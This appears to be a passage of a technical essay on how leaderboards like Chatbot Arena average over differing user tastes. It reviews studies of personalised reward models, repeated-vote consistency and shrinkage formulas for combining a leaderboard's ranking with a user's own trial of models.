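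Narrower groups, such as young programmers who vote for a particular party, could capture more of the individual variation. But each would contain fewer people, so its average would be noisier, and that noise would look like additional differences between groups unless the analyst subtracted it.

HUMAINE can't measure the variation within groups, because it has only about one comparison per participant.

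*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary populations that a Bradley-Terry leaderboard can't distinguish. In the first, 60% of people rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. The second has ten equally large groups with different rankings. In both populations, 60% of people prefer the alphabetically earlier model in every pair, so the leaderboards are identical. Each person's favourite is among the top three models in the second population, but in the first, those three are the ones that 40% of people like least.

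Haghtalab and colleagues propose a leaderboard that would rank a model preferred by such a minority near the top. To choose the top k models, their method requires each user to make a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k. For a list of any length, that is far more than the average Arena visitor makes.

### Repeated votes by the same people

No published study appears to report V_M, V_UM and V_E together from a design in which the same users repeatedly judged the same language models. The analysis of short stories in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* comes closest, because each reader compared the same two models repeatedly. Reader variance exceeded story-pair variance in 12 of 18 analyses. But each analysis compares only two models, so it can't estimate how widely models differ in general. The log-odds scale also fixes the noise variance in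 advance.

Other studies have part of the necessary design. In a pilot for HUMAINE, 514 Americans each used six models, but only once per model and with a different task each time. PRISM-X participants rated the same four models repeatedly, but the published analysis has no user-by-model term.

Repeated votes from the same user matter for the overall ranking too. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that one comparison per user isn't enough to recover each model's average value to the population. A majority that mildly prefers Model A and a minority that strongly prefers Model B can produce the same votes as a population that agrees. The paper therefore studies how many times the same user should compare the same pair on the same task.

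The larger Arena data may already contain enough repeated votes to estimate V_UM. Chen and colleagues analysed about 1.8 million votes from 491,867 voter identifiers. To see whether people had become harsher over time, they selected 3,437 cases in which the same identifier had judged the same pair of unchanged models more than a month apart. These cases include 11,642 votes from 1,292 identifiers. Votes for "both are bad" became more frequent even when the same voter judged the same pair. Chen and colleagues did not test whether voters consistently preferred the same model.

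Such a test would check whether one person's repeated votes on a pair agree more often than votes by different people on the same pair. If people had no personal taste, the two rates of agreement would be the same. The growing harshness would be a minor problem, because the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. The identifiers are a more serious problem because they come from network addresses, and one address may cover a whole household or office. This would make personal taste look weaker than it is. People who return to the same kind of prompt would make it look stronger, and the public data include the language and broad type of each prompt but not its text.

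## Whether a user's fitted preferences predict new choices

A separate ranking for each user always fits that user's past votes better than a shared ranking does, because the extra parameters also fit the noise. A stricter test is to use some of the choices to estimate a shared preference and each user's deviation from it, then predict the rest. The deviations should improve these predictions if they reflect lasting taste, but not if they are only noise.

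### From features of answers to user-by-model interaction

Researchers usually run this test on choices between single answers, which they describe by their features instead of by the model that wrote them. Suppose the only feature is how detailed an answer is. Let f be how detailed a model's answers typically are, and let δ be how many more rating points a user gives per unit of detail than the average user does. Then:

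UM = δ × (f − average f over models)

V_UM = variance of δ × variance of f

If δ has a standard deviation of 0.3 and f has a standard deviation of 1, V_UM is 0.3² × 1² = 0.09, as in the running example. It would be zero if all users valued detail equally, or if all models were equally detailed. With several unrelated features, V_UM is the sum of one such product for each feature.

A test on single answers can show whether users value different features, but not how much the models on a leaderboard differ in those features. For example, two answers to one prompt may differ greatly in detail even if the models that wrote them are equally detailed on average.

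### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, carried out the held-out test on two large datasets. They started from a reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which answers people prefer. It represents each answer as a list of 4,096 numbers, e. A user's reward for the answer is

reward = e · V(w + δ_u)

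V condenses the 4,096 numbers into a few features, which the method learns from everyone's choices. The weights w measure how much people in general value each feature, and δ_u is user u's deviation from those weights. The difference in reward between two answers is the log-odds that the user prefers one to the other, as in the Bradley-Terry model. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes shared features with user-specific weights as the standard form in research on personalisation. Eldagla and colleagues add the split into w and δ_u and a penalty on large values of each, which works like shrinkage.

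One dataset was Community Alignment, in which people chose the best of four answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected it from 3,603 annotators in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 of the annotators who worked in English, with a median of 225 pairs of answers each, and held back a fifth of the conversation turns for the final test. The other dataset was PRISM, whose participants rated answers on topics they chose. It provided 1,029 users but only about 15 held-out pairs for each.

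On Community Alignment, the original reward model predicted 64% of the held-out choices and the new method predicted 67%. The shared weights accounted for the whole improvement. Adding the personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across repeated fits. It didn't help users with at least 250 pairs either, though there were only 37 of them. On both datasets, a user's own weights predicted their choices about as well as another user's weights did.

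The shared preference also held for new people. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 annotators into two halves, weights fitted to one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, while the other half's own weights predicted 67.2%. But shared weights from PRISM predicted only 60% of the choices in Community Alignment, fewer than the original reward model did. The shared preference may therefore depend on who the people are and which answers they compare.

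### New users

A developer would also want to learn a new user's taste from a few choices. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the features and shared weights to 140 users, then estimated only δ_u for each of 60 others:

| Pairs from the new user | Accuracy, shared weights only | Accuracy with personal deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
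| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The personal deviation never helped. The losses with 5 and 10 pairs suggest that the penalty was too weak for so little data, since stronger shrinkage would have kept the deviation near zero. These results contrast with *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, which presents a similar method that needs only about 10 responses per user.

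### The earlier LoRe results

*LoRe* (2025) introduced the method that Eldagla and colleagues built on, and reported more accurate predictions than its baselines for both familiar and new users. Eldagla and colleagues found two faults in the code released with it. The more serious was that the code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A statistical model could therefore identify the preferred answer from the punctuation alone, in both the training and held-out data. Correcting the format reduced held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model.

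The other fault was that the code used an internal part of the reward model instead of the part that produces the score. Eldagla and colleagues report that the LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence that the formatting bug had affected the published accuracies. They mention no other reply.

After both faults were corrected, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the training choices on Community Alignment but only 61% of the held-out ones, which is a clear sign of overfitting. The corrections undermine LoRe's reported accuracies, but they don't show that every method of personalisation fails.

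### How strong a taste the test could detect

A method may find no personal preferences because it cannot detect them. To check for this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who liked and disliked different combinations of 10 qualities, so one shared set of weights predicted only 52% of their choices. Using each user's own weights raised accuracy to 91%.

They also replaced part of the preferences in the PRISM data with an artificial preference, which pointed in one direction for half the users and in the opposite direction for the rest. Held-out accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, even with only 15 pairs per user. However, even the weakest artificial preference in this test was strong enough to raise accuracy by 29 points, and all users differed along a single direction. The artificial users were also more consistent than people, because the researchers had removed pairs where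 a user was nearly indifferent. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be weaker or take a different form.

A rough calculation suggests that the result on Community Alignment rules out strong personal taste of a kind that eight features could express, but not weak personal taste. If such taste were as strong as shared taste, the personal deviations should have raised accuracy from 67% to about 73% or 74%, an improvement the test would almost certainly have detected. If the variance due to personal taste were only a tenth of that due to shared taste, the improvement would have been about 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

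The fitting procedure may also have kept the deviations small. Removing the penalty on them changed their contribution only slightly, to −0.0012 ± 0.0024. With about 135 training pairs per user, unpenalized deviations should have fitted some noise and made predictions a percentage point or two worse. Perhaps they stayed small because training stopped as soon as the results on a validation set levelled off.

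The features also limit the method to learning tastes that the reward model's 4,096 numbers capture and that enough users share or oppose. If one person dislikes a particular phrase and nobody else cares about it, a handful of common features will probably miss that dislike.

### PRISM-X and models fitted to one person

Kirk and colleagues tested fitted preferences differently, by letting people use a model trained on their own past ratings. The participants in PRISM-X had all rated answers for PRISM in 2023, and two years later they compared four versions of Llama. The base version had no training on PRISM. The pooled version was trained on data from all PRISM participants. The personalised version was trained on the same data but also had ten learned vectors for each participant, which it received along with the participant's prompt. The prompted version had no extra training but received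 a written description of the participant.

| Version | Share of choices after the first response | Average rating compared with base (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The comparison between the personalised and pooled versions is the closest to the held-out test. The personalised version's average rating was 1.46 points higher, about a quarter of its advantage over the base version. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035 after correction for multiple tests), but the difference in final rankings was not (p = 0.31). In choices after the first response, the personalised version would beat the pooled one about 53% of the time, a difference just short of significance after correction.

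Even the 1.46 points may not come entirely from matching people's tastes. The personalised version used a different training method as well as personal data, and the experiment did not test it with another participant's vectors. That test would show whether the participant's own vectors mattered. Eldagla and colleagues made a similar comparison between each user's weights and someone else's.

Participants' tastes had probably changed little in two years, since 92% agreed that their 2023 description of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share much of what they like. They also point out that the pooled version may already be partly personalised, because it can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to prefer. If participants raised the same topics as before, the pooled version would suit them without any information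 about who they were.

The written descriptions did not help, mainly because the prompted version gave shorter answers. In the first turn, each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Kirk and colleagues also caution that the models were small and the prompts were not optimised. Length alone doesn't explain why people liked the personalised version, which was still significantly ahead of the base version after adjustment for length. The adjustment reduced the pooled version's advantage more.

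The two studies are compatible if personal taste has a small effect, since an advantage of 53% to 47% would barely show up in held-out accuracy. In PRISM-X, a good match between person and model also raises the average rating of the personalised version, so the benefit appears in that version's main effect, M. On a leaderboard of fixed models, the same tastes would instead appear as user-by-model interaction.

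### Similar answers can hide disagreement

People can only show a difference in taste if the answers differ in a way they care about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about a loss. Some people would want a religious response and others a secular one, but a choice among four secular responses can't show which kind a person would want.

The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to see how often this happens. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. The prompts mostly concerned two contrasts from research on world values, secular versus traditional and self-expression versus survival. Participants in every country varied widely on both. But answers in English from 21 language models were almost all on the secular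 and self-expression side, and matched the scores of only 41% of participants.

The survey probably overstates how much people differ. Each person's score on one contrast is an average of about seven choices, so chance would spread the scores considerably even if everyone had the same values. Comparing two halves of each person's choices would show how much of the spread comes from lasting differences between people. The finding about the models doesn't have this problem, because each model answered all the prompts 20 times.

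Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether similar answers prevent a model from learning a preference. They had GPT-4o choose the answers to PRISM prompts that best expressed a given value, and fine-tuned models on those choices. Fine-tuning on choices among the original PRISM answers hardly increased how often the models expressed the value. When the researchers instead had one model write four answers representing diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because the labels came from GPT-4o, this experiment shows what a model can learn from varied answers but doesn't measure how consistent people are.

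Similarity among the answers users chose from could therefore explain why Eldagla and colleagues found no personal taste in PRISM. This explanation is weaker for Community Alignment, where annotators chose among deliberately varied answers. But the 200 annotators in that analysis all worked in English, and people from a wider range of countries might have differed more.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that people disagree for understandable reasons. In two datasets where several annotators judged the same pairs of answers, they clearly disagreed on 39% and 24% of pairs. The researchers examined samples of these disagreements by hand. Length played a part in about 40% of them, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. They conclude that individual taste causes most disagreements. However, the annotators judged each pair only once, so someone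 who preferred the shorter answer may not prefer short answers in general.

V_UM therefore depends on which models are compared. In the example with detail, suppose a new leaderboard lists models whose answers vary half as much in detail. V_UM falls from 0.09 to 0.3² × 0.5² = 0.0225, although the users are the same. If V_M stays at 0.09, user-by-model interaction falls from 50% to 20% of the lasting differences between models, and two random users disagree about the order of two random models 20% of the time instead of a third. If differences in detail also explain why people in general prefer some models, V_M shrinks too. The interaction's share then stays at 50%, but every user has less to gain from choosing carefully.

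Conversely, adding a model that gives traditional or very brief answers could raise V_UM even if no user's taste changes. A small V_UM among models with similar training therefore does not guarantee that a very different model would suit all users equally.

### Choices that people don't repeat

Even perfect knowledge of a user's taste can't predict choices the user makes at random. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat a choice. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later:

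| Original preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These samples are very small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 77%, and it should be wider because they came from only ten people. The difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance.

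If the rate is close to 68%, no method could predict more than about 80% of such choices on average. Someone who chooses one answer with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 80%. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because the study counted a change from a preference to a tie as a failure to repeat the preference.

Repeated choices are evidence of personal taste only if people agree with themselves more often than with one another. This study can't show whether they do, because each participant judged answers to their own questions. Researchers could measure agreement between people with Community Alignment, in which at least 10 annotators judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

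The main part of the study, with 87 participants, also found little benefit from personal information. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer that used it in 38.7% of comparisons and the other answer in 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal information whenever possible, these figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. A statistical model with the same 12 weights for everyone correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people outside the data used to fit it. Participants therefore seem to have had similar views about when personal information helps.

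Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings reflect no preference at all. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same PRISM participant had rated nearly identical answers to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same, and the ratings differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

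The 35-point figure applies only to the inconsistent cases, which the researchers selected for differing by at least 15 points. The 20% figure is also uncertain, because Ghafouri and colleagues report an average difference of 23.7 points over all 683 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with four fifths of the pairs differing by less than 15. People who send "Hello" several times may not be typical, and a greeting is not a good test of whether someone has stable views on more substantial answers.

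Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by hand and judged that 25 involved no real preference. In another 14, they thought the participant had formed an opinion on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer was balanced or evasive. They accept that someone who forms an opinion on the spot and prefers an answer 75% of the time has a weak but real preference, which a statistical model can estimate like any other probability. But they argue that this doesn't apply when there is no preference to estimate, or when ratings change with irrelevant details such as wording.

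People can be more consistent when the question is clearer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate how similar two answers were, then showed them some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their ratings were highly stable. Carelessness may therefore explain only part of the inconsistency in preferences, although that study used different annotators and a different task.

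## What an average says about one user

Most people who read a leaderboard have no record of their own choices, so they have to rely on the average. They need to know what it is an average of and how closely one person's choices are likely to match it.

### Votes and mean utility

A score based on votes is harder to interpret than an average rating. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that a Bradley-Terry leaderboard ranks models in the order of their average win rates, as long as it draws opponents in the same way for every model. A model's win rate averages users' probabilities of voting for it, so the strength of a user's preference counts only as far as it changes that user's probability.

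Economists call the benefit a person gets from an option its utility. Suppose we measure utility in log-odds, so that a user who prefers Model A by 1 unit votes for it 73% of the time. Here is an invented population with two kinds of user:

| | Share of users | Preference for Model A | Chance of voting for Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | +1 | 73.1% |
| Minority | 30% | −3 | 4.7% |
| Average | | −0.2 | 52.6% |

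Model A wins 52.6% of the votes and ranks first, but Model B's mean utility is 0.2 higher. The minority's preference is three times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the chance of a vote for Model A only about twice as far from 50% (45 points instead of 23), because that chance can't fall below zero.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use a similar population and let the minority's preference grow without limit. Model A would still win 0.7 × 73.1% = 51.2% of the votes even if the minority never voted for it. They also prove that this kind of reversal can't happen if users' deviations from the mean utility are symmetric, as in a bell curve. The population above is asymmetric because many users mildly prefer one model and a few strongly prefer the other. The running example assumes bell curves, so the model with the higher mean also wins most of the votes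 there.

It is unclear how often real populations are lopsided enough to matter. Aouad and colleagues tested their method on simulated people modelled on real ones. The standard way of fitting a single set of preferences disagreed with the population's average preference 12% of the time, and their method reduced this to 8%.

The claim that Model B is better on average also depends on treating log-odds as a measure of benefit. One user may vote against Model A 95% of the time because of a small, obvious flaw. Another may have much more at stake but vote less consistently because the better answer is hard to recognise. Adding up log-odds across users gives the first user more influence than the second.

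A reader who doesn't know which group they belong to has a 70% chance of being better off with Model A, but Model B has the higher expected benefit. The 52.6% on the leaderboard measures neither that chance nor the expected benefit.

### Populations that single votes can't distinguish

More voters would not solve the problem. Gölz and colleagues assume that every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each model, and that the log-odds of a user voting for one model over another are β times the difference in utility, so a larger β means more consistent voting. They construct a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special model and 0 from the others. Everyone else gets a tiny utility from each of the other models and 0 from the special one. With the right group sizes, every pair of models splits the votes equally.

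If each user votes only once, the votes then look like coin tosses, and no number of them reveals which model is special. Yet its average utility is higher than that of the others by a factor of

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This shortfall is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. With many models to choose from, no voting rule can guarantee a smaller one.

Gölz and colleagues apply the result to Chatbot Arena. The top model on a Bradley-Terry leaderboard can fall short of the best model by more than this factor, but by no more than its square, which is 6.4 when β is 5. This upper limit holds if the website draws the two models in each pair independently. Some uneven ways of pairing models remove the limit, which concerns Gölz and colleagues because the Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. When a single score per model cannot fit all the votes of a mixed population, the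 ranking depends on which pairs people see most. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when such a score can represent people's preferences.

These factors are worst cases over all possible populations. They show what single votes can't rule out, but they don't estimate the error in the Arena's actual ranking.

### How many repeated votes are enough

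Repeated votes by the same user reveal how consistent a preference is, and therefore how strong it is on the log-odds scale. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao work out how many a leaderboard would need if the same user compared the same two models on the same task several times. Let p be the user's chance of voting for Model A. The log-odds are then an infinite sum:

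log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Since p^k is the chance that Model A wins k votes in a row, d votes per user are enough to estimate the first d terms. A single vote gives only the first term, 2p − 1, which contains the same information as the share of votes. In the population with the 70% majority, the first term averages +0.05, in favour of Model A. The sum is +0.01 after seven terms, −0.01 after eight, and eventually −0.2. With this method, each user would have to vote eight times on the same comparison before Model B came out ahead.

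Aiyer and Shao prove that a number of repeated votes proportional to log(1/Δ) is both necessary and sufficient, where Δ is the smallest gap in mean utility between any two models. Each halving of the gap therefore adds a roughly constant number of votes per user and task. A simpler method, which estimates each user's utilities within the permitted range and then averages them, can need a number proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap can quadruple it. The simpler method has a bias that adding users doesn't remove. If a user's true preference is at the top of the range, chance can push the estimate down but not up.

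The proof allows users' tastes to differ in any way, but it makes other strong assumptions: utilities lie between 0 and 1, β is known and the same for everyone, and repeated votes are independent. Someone who sees the same comparison eight times may remember their earlier votes and repeat them. The extra votes would then add no information, and a weak preference would look like a strong one.

The paper's experiments are more reassuring about ordinary votes. Aiyer and Shao sorted prompts from Arena data into 30 clusters and built artificial preferences for five models from the votes in each cluster. With the actual mix of prompts, one vote per sampled prompt was enough to recover the order of mean utility, given enough prompts. Single votes failed only when the mix was close to one the researchers had designed to mislead the simple method. In that case, two of the three better methods needed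 four votes per prompt, and the simple method needed 96. The third better method needed 16 with every mix.

However, the preferences in each cluster are averages over many voters, so the experiment leaves out disagreement between people who ask similar things. It also sets β to 1, so no preference can exceed 1 unit of log-odds, which rules out a minority with a preference of 3 units like the one in the invented population.

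Repetition also requires many votes. In the most difficult Arena-based case, even with 100,000 sampled prompts and 32 votes on each, or 3.2 million votes in total, one of the better methods recovered the full order in only 60% of simulations.

### The chance that the average is right for one user

Suppose that the leaderboard does show the true mean gap between two models. Call this gap D. A random user's own gap is

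D + (UM_A − UM_B)

If the interactions are normally distributed and independent, the user's gap has a mean of D and a variance of 2V_UM. Model A is better for the user when the gap is positive, which happens with probability

Φ(D / √(2V_UM))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the running example √(2V_UM) is 0.42, so a gap of 0.3 gives Φ(0.71) = 76%. The rest are the 24% of users mentioned earlier, who would be better off with Model B. The table shows how this probability changes:

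| Gap between averages | V_UM = 0.01 | V_UM = 0.03 | V_UM = 0.09 | V_UM = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% | 66% | 59% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 89% | 76% | 69% |
| 0.6 | over 99% | 99% | 92% | 84% |

These percentages depend only on the ratio of the gap to the spread of tastes, so doubling the gap has the same effect as cutting V_UM to a quarter. A precise leaderboard doesn't change them, since they already assume that D is exact.

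The formula can mislead if tastes don't follow a bell curve. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) gives a medical example in which a treatment has a positive mean effect but only 49.75% of people benefit, because outliers pull up the mean. The paper also distinguishes the chance that one person does better with the treatment than without it from the chance that a treated person does better than a different, untreated one. In the running example, a random user's long-run rating of Model A exceeds a different user's long-run rating of Model B only 62% of the time, because leniency no longer cancels out. The same problem arises when someone compares one reviewer's opinion of Model A with another's opinion of Model B.

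A user's tastes for similar models may also be correlated. A user who dislikes the tone of one version will probably dislike it in the next. If the correlation is ρ, the variance of the user's gap falls to 2V_UM(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, an average gap of 0.3 means 84% of users are better off with the leading model, compared with 76% if there were no correlation.

Arena votes fit this idea. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, find that votes between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive, in log-odds, as Bradley-Terry scores predict. The effect is weaker between models of different sizes from the same generation. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models imply 60.3%. Shared tastes for related models could explain this, but similar answers may also be easier to compare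 within a single vote. Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena data can't separate the two explanations. If shared taste contributes, an average gap is a safer guide to upgrading a familiar model than to switching to an unrelated one.

### What the wrong choice costs

A user who picks the wrong model loses the difference between the two. If everyone chooses the model with the better average, the average loss over all users, compared with everyone choosing the model that suits them, is

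s × φ(D/s) − D × Φ(−D/s)

where s is √(2V_UM) and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With a V_UM of 0.09, the results in rating points per task are:

| Gap between averages | Users better served by the other model | Average loss for these users | Average loss over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 24% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 0.19 | 0.02 |

When two models are almost level on average, the wrong choice is both more common and worse for the people who make it. The models are not interchangeable, because a typical user in the running example still clearly prefers one of them.

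Someone could use the less suitable model every day for weeks without noticing the loss of 0.25 points, because noise alone gives single ratings a standard deviation of 1.00. Whether the loss matters depends on how many tasks the person has and how much is at stake in each.

### Combining the average with a personal trial

A user who tries both models has two estimates of their own gap between the models. The leaderboard's estimate is D, and the user's true gap varies around it with variance 2V_UM. The user's own estimate, d, is the average gap on n tasks given to both models. It varies around the true gap with variance 2(V_TM + V_E)/n, because the chosen tasks may happen to favour one model and ratings contain noise.

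Suppose the user gives a weight of w to d and 1 − w to D. The combined estimate has an error variance of

(1 − w)² × 2V_UM + w² × 2(V_TM + V_E)/n

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = V_UM / (V_UM + (V_TM + V_E)/n)

This is shrinkage: the user's own result moves towards the population's average, and it moves further when the trial is short. *From concepts, theory, and evidence of heterogeneity of treatment effects* describes such an estimate as a form of inverse-variance-weighted average. With 10 tasks the two error variances are 0.18 and 0.224, and 1/0.224 is 45% of the sum of their inverses. The table gives the standard deviation of the error in rating points:

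| Tasks given to each model | Weight on own results | Error, leaderboard only | Error, own results only | Error, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The user's results become more accurate than the leaderboard after 13 tasks. The earlier figure of seven tasks was based on correlation with the user's long-run scores, and correlation doesn't fall when a short trial exaggerates the gaps between models.

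Suppose Model A leads by 0.3 points on the leaderboard, but Model B leads by 0.2 in the user's own trial. After 10 tasks, the combined estimate is 0.55 × 0.3 − 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.08 in favour of Model A, which still has about a 60% chance of being the better model for this user. If Model B has the same lead after 50 tasks, the estimate is 0.10 in its favour, and it has about a 70% chance of being the better model. To justify switching, Model B would need a lead of at least 0.37 points in a 10-task trial, but only 0.07 in a 50-task trial.

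Araujo and colleagues describe the same two extremes in medicine. A doctor who can't experiment on the current patient should use other patients' results, but after a very long series of comparisons on one patient, those results hardly matter. Between these extremes, a weighted average of the patient's own results and other patients' results may do better.

A worked example in Senn (2024), *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, shows how strong the shrinkage can be. Twelve simulated asthma patients alternate between two drugs, mostly for three cycles each. The average advantage of the better drug is about 195 ml of breath, but the patients' own averages range from 50 to 348 ml. Chance alone would produce almost as much variation, so this range is weak evidence that the drug works seven times as well for some patients as for others. A standard calculation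 from Senn's figures gives a patient's three comparisons a weight of only about 0.14, so the best estimate for the patient who averaged 348 ml is about 216 ml.

The right weight on the user's own results depends on V_UM, which no published study of language models has measured directly. If V_UM were 0.01 instead of 0.09, that weight would be 0.08 after 10 tasks and 0.31 after 50. Under either value, most of the weight should go to the leaderboard after three tasks and to the user's own results after 200.

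An imprecise leaderboard should get less weight. For the leaderboard with 50 users and 10 tasks, sampling error raises the weight on the user's own results after 10 tasks from 0.45 to 0.49. A leaderboard based on very different tasks or voters should get even less weight. If the user will only ever need the model for the tasks in the trial, V_TM is no longer a source of error and drops out of the formula.

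The leaderboard can also help a user choose which models to try, but the top few may all appeal to the same people. Haghtalab and colleagues propose that if more than 1/k of users prefer a model to everything on a list of k models, the list should include it. In their imaginary population, where 60% of users have one taste and 40% have the opposite, the top three models break this rule because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer the bottom model to all three. In experiments based on Arena data, they found that Bradley-Terry rankings can break it too. A user who dislikes the leading models should therefore try one with a different style before concluding that nothing better exists.

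### From "best on average" to "best for me"

The usual argument from a leaderboard to a personal choice needs more premises than people tend to state:

1. The leaderboard ranks models by their average benefit to users.
2. The reader is like a random user from the population behind the leaderboard.
3. The reader's tasks are like the tasks on the leaderboard.
4. A model that is better on average is better for every user.
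5. Nothing outside the scores affects the choice.

If all five are true, the top model is the best one for the reader.

Vote share is an imperfect guide to average benefit because votes understate strong preferences, as in the population with a 30% minority. A clear lead removes much of this problem. If no user prefers either model by more than 3 units of log-odds, which means voting for it about 95% of the time, a model that wins more than about 56% of the votes against a rival must also have the higher mean utility. A lead of 52% to 48% does not guarantee this.

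People who vote on a public website are volunteers, not a random sample from a population that includes the reader. Senn raises the same problem for clinical trials, where it is hard to say which population the patients could represent. He suggests analysing the results as if the patients were a random sample, while accepting that the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

A ranking by people similar to a user may match that user's tastes more closely, but tastes also differ within groups. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) points out that two people with identical recorded traits can respond differently to the same treatment, even when each person's responses are averaged over many repetitions.

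The average applies to a reader who is exchangeable with the voters in the sense defined earlier, even if that reader isn't typical. A difference in age or place of birth matters only if there is evidence linking it to a preference for one model. A programmer who knows that programmers prefer Model B has such evidence and should use it.

**Similar tasks.** A reader whose tasks differ from most of those on the leaderboard can often correct for the difference by reweighting the results, as described earlier, unless the leaderboard has few or no votes on tasks like theirs.

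Averages alone can't show that a model is better for every user. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* notes that inferring an individual's effect from a population's average requires an extra assumption, such as that the effect is the same for everyone. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* adds that an average may not describe even most people, for instance if responses form two separate clusters. On average, people with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol, but a study that followed 30 individuals found that the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

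By contrast, *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* reviewed clinical trials and found that in most of them, treatment barely changed or even reduced the variation in patients' outcomes. It concluded that a constant effect is a reasonable assumption for most published trials of this type. But the variance can stay the same even when individual effects differ. We can also infer little about taste in written answers from evidence about drugs.

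A reader only needs the advantage to have the same direction for each user, even if its size varies. The direction holds for almost everyone when the gap is 0.6 and V_UM is 0.01, but it reverses for a quarter of users when the gap is 0.3 and V_UM is 0.09.

The same review argues that even when a treatment works equally well for everyone, people may reasonably choose differently because they weigh its harms and costs differently. Similarly, a model that leads by 0.3 points may cost more or respond more slowly. Arena voters don't see either model's price, so their votes can't reflect it. The reader can still weigh the average against the price when choosing a model.

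### The best guess can usually be wrong

The premise that fails most easily is that the gap between two models is the same for every user, but a more modest conclusion doesn't need it. If the reader can be treated as a randomly chosen user, the reader's expected gap equals the average gap, however widely users differ. Choosing the model with the higher mean utility therefore gives the reader the highest expected benefit, even if that model isn't better for everyone.

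The model with the highest average may not be the best one for most users. Suppose that the top model of ten is the best choice for 25% of users, and that no other model is best for more than 10%. Without further information, a reader who picks the top model has a 75% chance of missing the one that is best for them, compared with at least 90% for any other model.

The model with the highest expected benefit can also differ from the one most likely to suit the reader. In the population with a 70% majority, A is more likely to suit the reader, but B has the higher expected utility because someone in the minority who chooses A loses three times as much utility as someone in the majority who chooses B.

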